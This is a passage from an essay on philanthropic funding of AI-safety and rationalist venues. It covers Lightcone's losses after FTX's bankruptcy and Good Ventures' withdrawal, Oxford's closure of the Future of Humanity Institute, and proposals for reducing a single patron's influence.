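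Interpretability also has commercial value to companies such as Anthropic, so it can keep growing even if philanthropists lose interest. Agent foundations depends much more on philanthropists because it has no obvious use in a product. Foundations have continued to pay for interpretability research outside companies, so the field's recent growth probably has several causes.

Myers's findings suggest one way to tell whether a funder has changed a field's direction. Established scientists rarely move far from their existing topics for money, so a sudden increase in papers by people who already worked on something similar would be weak evidence that the funder had done so. An increase in papers by newcomers would be stronger evidence, especially if it was larger in the 21 areas of Coefficient Giving's 2025 call than in similar areas outside it.

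## What happened when large funders withdrew

Habryka explained in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* that Lightcone's main funders in 2022 were Open Philanthropy, SFF and FTX's foundation. By the end of 2024, Lightcone could expect no more money from two of them.

| Year | FTX | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Gives Lightcone about $4 million, then files for bankruptcy on November 11 | Support Lightcone again in September |
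| 2023 | Tries to contact Lightcone about the grants | Make two more grants to Lightcone, one of them an exit grant |
| 2024 | Sues in May and later settles | Good Ventures announces in June that it is leaving some subjects |
| 2025 | | Good Ventures reopens a few subjects in October |
| 2026 | | Moskovitz plans to give money through Lightcone Commons |

### FTX asks for its money back

According to Habryka, FTX paid its grants to Lightcone between March and October 2022, mostly for the Berkeley office, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It also covered a $1 million deposit on the hotel that became Lighthaven. Habryka wrote in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* that FTX never gave money directly for the campus but encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively.

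US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company reclaim some earlier payments, even from a charity that has already spent them, because a failing company could otherwise give its money away to keep it from the people it owes. FTX wanted back both the grants and the deposit, about $5 million in all. Habryka objected that Lightcone had never owned the deposit. A title company was holding it and should have returned it around the time the hotel sale closed, a week before the bankruptcy.

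Lightcone had spent or committed almost all of the grants by the time FTX failed. It ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. Habryka asked both remaining funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave barely enough to cover what Lightcone already owed. On lawyers' advice, Habryka did not answer some of FTX's messages, and he later thought his silence was a mistake.

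Lightcone offered FTX about $700,000, or 17.5 cents for each dollar of FTX's grants. FTX rejected the offer and sued, and Lightcone eventually settled for $1.7 million. Legal fees took another 15 percent of the grants, bringing the total to roughly 60 percent.

Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation supplied the $1.7 million. They treated $1.29 million of it as an advance on later gifts, which left about $410,000 as an outright gift.

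Tallinn holds back half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone until Lightcone has repaid the advance. SFF therefore matched donations to the 2026 fundraiser at 12.5 percent, not the 25 percent Lightcone had applied for. If SFF matched all of the roughly $1.46 million in gifts on Lightcone's donation page, the lower rate cost Lightcone about $182,000 that year because of work it had done in 2022.

Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of CEA, paid FTX as much as it had received from FTX in 2022. One commenter asked why Lightcone had not offered to do the same. Habryka answered that he probably would have returned the money if Lightcone had still had it. Another commenter had some sympathy for charities in this position, but pointed out that they had at least got some use out of the money, while FTX's victims had got nothing.

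If a grant turns out to be stolen money, an operator with savings can return it, but one that spends each grant as it arrives has to find a new donor to fund the repayment. The Royal Society's habit of investing half of any surplus would have helped, but few funders give a young organisation enough to build a reserve.

### Good Ventures leaves some subjects

Open Philanthropy began withdrawing from Lightcone before Good Ventures announced anything. In 2023 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for LessWrong but gave most of Lightcone's other work only an exit grant. Habryka says this was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed Grants, the forerunner of Lightcone Commons.

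In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of subjects and, by default, would not enter new ones in the near future. The subjects it was leaving made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than 10 percent of any one programme.

A cut that is small for a funder can be very large for a grantee. The 2023 grant for LessWrong and new projects was $2.59 million over two years, or about $1.3 million a year. That is 0.13 percent of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, but 43 percent of the roughly $3 million a year that Lightcone was spending by 2024.

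Good Ventures did not publish a list of the subjects. Grantees and other people in the field pieced one together:

| Subject | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Digital minds, or whether AI systems could matter morally for their own sake | Good Ventures declined to fund it, then changed its mind in October 2025 |
| Farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp and insects | The Navigation Fund promised to sustain one group's insect work through 2026 |
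| Wild animals | The same group had no secure replacement |
| Building the rationalist community, which included Lightcone | SFF and individual donors kept Lightcone open |

The group in the table is Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. It also seems to have lost funding for research on digital minds. It found some replacement funding, but no long-term commitments.

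Digital minds differed slightly from the other cases because Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to make it a new focus area and Good Ventures said no. Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, invited other donors interested in the subject to get in touch. He apologised to the grantees for the surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

### Competing explanations

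Good Ventures said it had expanded too fast. Each new subject took up its leaders' time and energy, and it wanted to concentrate on work they felt more "bought in" on. It took responsibility for the decision to withdraw, saying that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it, and told grantees that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked why research on digital minds would take more of anyone's time than technical AI safety research. Habryka suspected that the stated reason, lack of time, was a polite way of saying that Moskovitz and Tuna did not value these subjects or found them embarrassing. He thought Good Ventures had drawn up a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. Lightcone's case partly supports him, since it works on AI safety, which Good Ventures was still funding generously.

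Moskovitz accepted that reputation was part of the reason but objected when people treated it as the whole reason. For example, he had thought about insects for a long time without becoming convinced that they deserved money more than chickens, cows or pigs did, and he found it tiring to answer for grants he doubted. He also didn't want to discover that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed. He thought rationalists made room for such people by "decoupling", or judging an idea separately from its associations.

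Another commenter noticed that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned subjects that Good Ventures was continuing to fund. This counts against the simplest version of the reputation theory. Moskovitz replied that there would still be plenty of criticism, but that doing fewer things would attract less.

I find Moskovitz's version the most convincing, partly because it doesn't flatter him. He admitted that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave these decisions to its staff, and that he couldn't get to know every grantee himself. He preferred giving up some valuable projects to staying responsible for a community he disagreed with, even if supporting it did more good than harm.

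Under any of these explanations, Lightcone could not have kept the money by running a better forum, but it might have by avoiding certain people and opinions. That makes this kind of withdrawal worrying for a place where people are supposed to argue freely.

### The chilling effect

In the same discussion, Moskovitz asked Habryka to distinguish between Open Philanthropy and the people who worked there. As far as he knew, nobody had lost their job over the dispute, and many of the staff agreed with Habryka and wanted to keep working with him. But he trusted Habryka's impression of how they felt, so he accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He wrote that he had not intended this and would try to reduce it. Some copies of the discussion omit his name, but the comment is on his forum profile.

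The admission is some evidence of the effect, since a funder has little reason to exaggerate it. However, Moskovitz didn't work in the office and was relying on Habryka, who had just lost his support. Neither of them gave an example in this exchange of someone withholding an opinion. The comment was also about grantmakers rather than people who write on forums. Grantmakers can still pass the effect on, since an officer who expects Moskovitz to dislike a venue may never propose a grant to it.

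Moskovitz probably made the problem worse by declining to explain specific decisions. He thought details would give critics more to attack, so he chose to be "less legible". Suppose a funder rules out one of ten subjects, but applicants suspect it of ruling out any of four. They may then avoid three subjects it would have funded.

Habryka was willing to tell Moskovitz that he thought the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world". But Good Ventures had already ruled out further grants to Lightcone, so he risked little by saying so. A researcher whose grant was up for renewal would have had more reason to hesitate.

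### A partial return

On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, more proposals on right-of-centre AI policy and in a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, because it was already working more with other donors.

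Habryka had claimed earlier that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund anything associated with the American right. Others thought this was too strong, since Open Philanthropy had paid for criminal justice work at the American Conservative Union in 2021. Good Ventures' new openness to right-of-centre policy work suggests that Habryka was at least partly right about the period after June 2024.

In the fifteen months before Good Ventures came back, somebody on a one-year grant at a small research group could have run out of money, taken a job elsewhere and lost touch with the subject.

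The announcement did not mention rationalist community building. Two months later, in the fundraising appeal *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, Habryka (2025) was still telling donors that political constraints, not doubts about Lightcone's work, kept large institutions from supporting it. He was asking for money, so he had an obvious reason to put it that way. Eli Rose's account of the timing partly supports him, but Rose didn't know what Open Philanthropy's staff would have decided if Good Ventures had stayed.

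In July 2026 the launch announcement for *Lightcone Commons* listed Moskovitz for about $5 million in the first round, and $10 million over the first year if that round went well. He keeps control of this money, so it is not a grant to Lightcone, but Lightcone charges a 3 percent fee. On $5 million the fee would be $150,000, or less if Lightcone gave him the discount it offers large donors. He would be paying Lightcone again, as a customer, at about a ninth of the yearly rate of the 2023 grant for LessWrong.

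### What stopped and what survived

Lightcone's annual spending fell from about $8 million to about $3 million. Some of the drop would have happened anyway, because it had been renovating a hotel in 2022. Two of its three big funders had gone, and half of the third's money was going towards the FTX settlement. Habryka estimated very roughly that its old sources would now supply only a sixth of what they had in 2022. A sixth of $8 million is about $1.3 million, so Lightcone had to find more than half of its smaller budget elsewhere.

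Individuals supplied much of the difference. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, who co-founded two others, gave $1 million each. Scott Alexander gave $100,000. McCaleb also finances the Navigation Fund, which rescued the insect research, so he helped replace Good Ventures in two different subjects. Buterin and McCaleb both made their money in cryptocurrency, as FTX had, so another crash in that industry could have hurt Lightcone again.

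LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Lighthaven all survived. LessWrong's traffic reached a record in 2025, although visits from AI agents inflated the figures. The Berkeley office closed on March 24, 2023, only partly for lack of money. According to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, Habryka had been losing faith in the community the office served since before FTX failed, and the collapse strengthened his doubts. The lawsuit took up most of his energy for a year and delayed his plan for a research institute in Berkeley.

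A well-known forum can lose two of its three largest funders and stay open if a few rich people like it enough to donate. Venues with fewer wealthy readers may not be able to do the same. Lightcone's story is also unusually easy to follow because it survived and keeps publishing long appeals for money. A small workshop series that shut down after losing its FTX grant would have left much less of a public record.

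It is harder to tell whether the withdrawals changed what people worked on. Like the hurricane that cancelled the political scientists' conference, FTX's collapse had nothing to do with the quality of the venues it affected. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and interest in AI safety grew quickly afterwards, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate. Good Ventures chose which subjects to leave, partly because they were controversial, so those subjects might have developed differently from the others even if it had kept funding them.

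Digital minds offers the best chance of a fair test of whether the work depended on funding, because Good Ventures first refused to fund the subject and then agreed to. Someone could count papers and forum posts about it from 2023 to 2027, separating writers who depended on grants from those who wrote in their spare time. If funding mattered, the grant-funded writers' output should have dropped after June 2024 and recovered some time after October 2025, while the spare-time writers' output should have changed much less.

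## Who controls a venue, and proposals to limit a patron's influence

Good Ventures could stop funding Lightcone, but it could not dismiss Habryka, sell Lighthaven or delete a post from LessWrong. Other people hold those powers and could use any of them to threaten a venue's independence.

| Power | LessWrong | EA Forum | Typical shared office | arXiv | Royal Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint the board | Habryka | No board of its own; CEA runs it | The operating nonprofit | Cornell and Simons, four directors each | Fellows elect the Council |
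| Dismiss the director | The board, which Habryka can change | CEA | The nonprofit's board | The board | The Council |
| Own the building or lend against it | Tallinn's company lends against Lighthaven | Needs no building | The landlord | Cornell Tech provides offices | The Crown Estate is the landlord |
| Admit and remove content or people | Lightcone's moderators | CEA's moderators | The operator | Staff and volunteer moderators | Journal editors |
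| Stop much of the money | No single donor | Coefficient Giving | One or two grantmakers | Simons and two other large donors | The government, for the grants the Society distributes |

Lightcone has three directors: Habryka, Daniel Kokotajlo and a LessWrong user known as Vaniver. Habryka appointed the other two and calls the board fairly ordinary. But as Lightcone's sole member under its bylaws, he can remove directors without giving a reason. The bylaws also allow a board of one, so he could dismiss both colleagues and run Lightcone alone. This protects LessWrong from a hostile takeover, but it leaves donors as the main check on Habryka.

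Tallinn's power over Lighthaven is also likely to last. An anonymous critic, CinnasVerses, quotes a June 2026 LessWrong post that describes the loan as an interest-only mortgage. If so, Lightcone could pay $1 million a year for 20 years and still owe the full $20 million.

### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

In April 2024 Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), although donors wanted to support the institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. It held some of the earliest academic conferences on AI risk, and its staff helped start the blog that LessWrong grew out of.

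FHI's early funding affected its research. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The insurer Amlin supplied a fifth of FHI's money up to 2016, and FHI studied what happens when insurers all rely on the same risk models. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. These grants let FHI choose its own subjects, and it grew to about 40 staff.

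But Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy controlled FHI's hiring and handled its grants. In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising, and FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. A philanthropic funder also offered to fund an expansion of FHI's Covid forecasting project, but the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received.

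FHI's staff complained of slow procedures. They invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it once took to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The faculty complained that staff travelled without risk assessments and that FHI once left it paying for a visitor's forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for neglecting relations with the university. Sandberg also thinks FHI put too little effort into university politics.

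In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him, then concluded in August that he did not hold racist views. According to Bostrom, Oxford later said that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure and that the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* includes the university's public statement, which thanked the researchers but gave no reason for the closure.

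The faculty's side of the story is thinly reported. Its chair declined to speak to Ough, and most of Ough's sources had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Ough's magazine also received money from Open Philanthropy, as the article discloses. Still, FHI's closing statement gives clear dates: the freeze began in 2020, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

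FHI's leaders considered moving to another part of Oxford or leaving the university, but staff valued the connection. Its AI governance team did leave in 2021 and survived as an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Ough mentions the Global Priorities Institute as a more conventional centre that had survived in the same faculty, but it closed in July 2025.

Another rich donor would probably not have saved FHI, because the faculty could refuse new money and was already preventing FHI from spending the money it had. Having more funders helps a venue survive the loss of one patron, but its host can still refuse donations or block spending.

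### Two large funders or one twice as big

Jack Lewars argued in 2026 that a second funder of Coefficient Giving's size would be better than making Coefficient Giving twice as big. He manages a global health fund and runs Ultra Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Firms like his could gain clients if more donors set up their own programmes, so he tells readers to discount his advice.

Based on 2025 figures for AI safety, the concentration index would rise to 0.71 if Coefficient Giving doubled its budget, but fall to 0.36 if a second funder of the same size entered the field, even though total funding would be the same in both cases.

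Lewars worries most about grantees that no other funder could rescue. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. This is more direct evidence of funders' influence than Moskovitz's second-hand account of a chilling effect, although Lewars doesn't name the organisations or say whether they changed their plans.

A second funder could also make up for what the first one overlooks. Lewars thinks people in separate organisations are more likely to disagree usefully than colleagues in the same office. And if a scandal or a fall in one fortune destroyed a funder, as happened with FTX, the other could keep some grantees operating.

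One organisation is also unlikely to be good at making both large and small grants. A $100 million grant needs long investigation, while a new group asking for $100,000 may run out of money before an investigation ends. Smaller funders also tend to follow the largest one's judgments, so its priorities can determine which projects get evaluated at all.

Lewars doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year. Coefficient Giving may already be an exception. Its forecast for AI safety in 2026 was two and a half times its 2025 total. In July it also announced a separate $1 billion gift to GiveWell, though passing money to another grantmaker is much easier than finding hundreds of good projects.

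Lewars's historical example is Warren Buffett, who in 2006 promised most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building a foundation of comparable size. In July 2026 Buffett left the Gates Foundation out of his annual gifts and sent nearly $6 billion in shares to his children's foundations (Revell, 2026, *Warren Buffett excludes Gates Foundation from his annual donations of Berkshire stock*). Lewars does not claim that Buffett was worried about concentration. The example also supports the opposite view, because the Gates Foundation still had Gates's own fortune, whereas grantees of a separate Buffett foundation might have lost all their funding if he had changed his mind.

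There are good objections to creating more large funders. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation might hire them from Coefficient Giving and weaken it. If both organisations hire people who went to the same conferences and read the same forums, they may also share the same blind spots. Lewars answers that about 260,000 aid professionals have recently lost their jobs. Hiring from this group would help a global health funder, but few of them could judge a proposal on interpretability.

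He accepts that inexperienced funders would make worse grants at first. He thinks the long-term benefits are worth it, but a donor who expects dangerous AI within five years has less reason to agree. He also accepts that two funders may each pay in full for the same project unless they spend time coordinating. To reduce these problems, he suggests enlarging existing medium-sized grantmakers before creating new ones.

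The most plausible rivals to Good Ventures are Anthropic's co-founders, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation. A second giant funder of AI safety might therefore make the field less dependent on Moskovitz but more dependent on people and institutions with a stake in an AI company.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having more funders also makes it more likely that one of them will pay for a harmful project. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of well-meaning people who can each take some action alone. If everyone follows their own judgment, someone will act more often than is best for the group, because only the most optimistic person needs to think the action is worthwhile.

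Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one, and the funders judge independently. With *n* funders, the chance that at least one backs it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The chance is 10 percent with one funder and 41 percent with five. Lewars replies that the new money could create fewer than fifteen large funders, not hundreds. Fifteen would still be too many if they worked separately, since the chance would be 79 percent.

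His better reply is that funders can talk to one another, while a sole funder has no equal to talk it out of a mistake. Suppose each funder also wrongly rejects a particular good project 30 percent of the time. The results then depend on how many funders must approve a project before anyone pays for it:

| Rule | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides alone | 10% | 30% |
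| Any one of five can approve | 41% | 0.2% |
| At least two of five must approve | 8% | 3% |
| At least three of five must approve | 1% | 16% |

Requiring two approvals makes five funders better than one at both tasks. But it would take more work, because several funders would need to examine each risky project. The benefit would also shrink if the funders made the same mistakes. If all five relied on one adviser, they would be no safer than a single funder.

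Funders could achieve something similar by telling each other which projects they have rejected. If good and harmful projects are equally common, a funder who likes a project can be 88 percent confident that it is good. If the other four funders have independently rejected it, that confidence should fall to 8 percent. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* examines how the curse weakens when people learn from others' choices.

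They would also need to share their reasons, because a refusal to fund a project, like Good Ventures' refusal to fund Lightcone, may be weak evidence of the project's quality.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people give weight to what others in their position think before acting alone. Applying it to every grant would bring back the dominant view that Lewars wants to avoid. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that independent action is often valuable, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. A sensible compromise would be to require a second approval for projects that could do serious harm, such as by speeding up dangerous AI research, but not for routine expenses like a forum's hosting bill.

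### What other remedies would cost

An endowment like the Royal Society's gives a venue the most freedom from its donors. To produce the full $2 million Lightcone wants each year, an endowment would have to hold about $50 million, which AI safety donors may prefer to spend on research now. It would also remove the main check on Habryka, so donors would have good reason to ask for an independent board first, or to give Lightcone a smaller reserve covering a year or two.

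A venue could instead charge members and let them elect part of its board, much as the Royal Society does. If LessWrong relied on $100 memberships, it would need 20,000 members, but only about 600 people donated to an earlier appeal. A smaller scheme could still give users some control, provided Habryka gave up the power to dismiss the board members they elected. The scheme would need free or cheap memberships for students, and protection against a group that signs up just before an election.

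A popular venue loses little by capping one donor's share of its budget. With a 40 percent cap, a patron can give at most two thirds as much as everybody else combined. If the others give $600,000, the patron can add only $400,000, so a venue that needs $2 million has to turn down money it can't replace. A new workshop with only one donor could never start under such a cap. METR's founder and Habryka have both described limits on money from AI company employees. These limits are easier to meet because other donors can still give more. Any cap should apply to a donor's total giving, including gifts made through different grantmakers.

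Disclosing conflicts of interest is much easier, though it works best when the conflicted person also steps aside. Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford, as a conference venue in 2022, with a grant from Open Philanthropy. Lewars says the officer who assessed the grant sat on the recipient's board, and that asking a colleague to assess it would have taken almost no effort. He says the house cost £14.9 million and sold for £6 million in 2025. He accepts that the loss alone doesn't prove the grant was a bad decision, but he thinks the building was plainly unsuitable. A defender of the grant suggested that a funder on the board could help make sure the recipient spent the money well, but the officer could have done that without also assessing the grant.

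When a patron leaves, a multi-year exit grant gives a venue time to find other money, and the venue doesn't have to please that patron in the meantime. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives scientists it drops two more years of funding. If Good Ventures had done the same for all the subjects it left in 2024, the grants would have cost less than 5 percent of its annual giving in each of those years. Researchers on digital minds, one of those subjects, would still have had money when Good Ventures returned to it in October 2025.

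A partial lottery chooses at random among applicants who pass a review. New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation have used partial lotteries for some research grants. Applicants gain less by guessing a funder's tastes, but some excellent applicants will lose to adequate ones. Partial lotteries suit workshops, travel grants and desks in a shared office better than a forum, which has no close substitute.

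A funder can also promise editorial independence in the grant agreement. FAccT already keeps sponsors out of decisions about papers and speakers. A grant to a forum could go further by forbidding the funder to withhold agreed payments because of a post or a moderation decision. A well-meaning funder would give up almost nothing by agreeing to this. The promise would protect the venue only until the grant ended, because the funder could refuse to renew it without saying why, so a longer grant would give the venue longer protection.

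FHI needed a similar agreement with its host. In 2022 it lost the ability to update its own website. An agreement could have specified who controlled hiring, how quickly the faculty had to process grants, and what FHI could take with it if it left. A centre can best negotiate such terms before it joins a university, while it can still go elsewhere.
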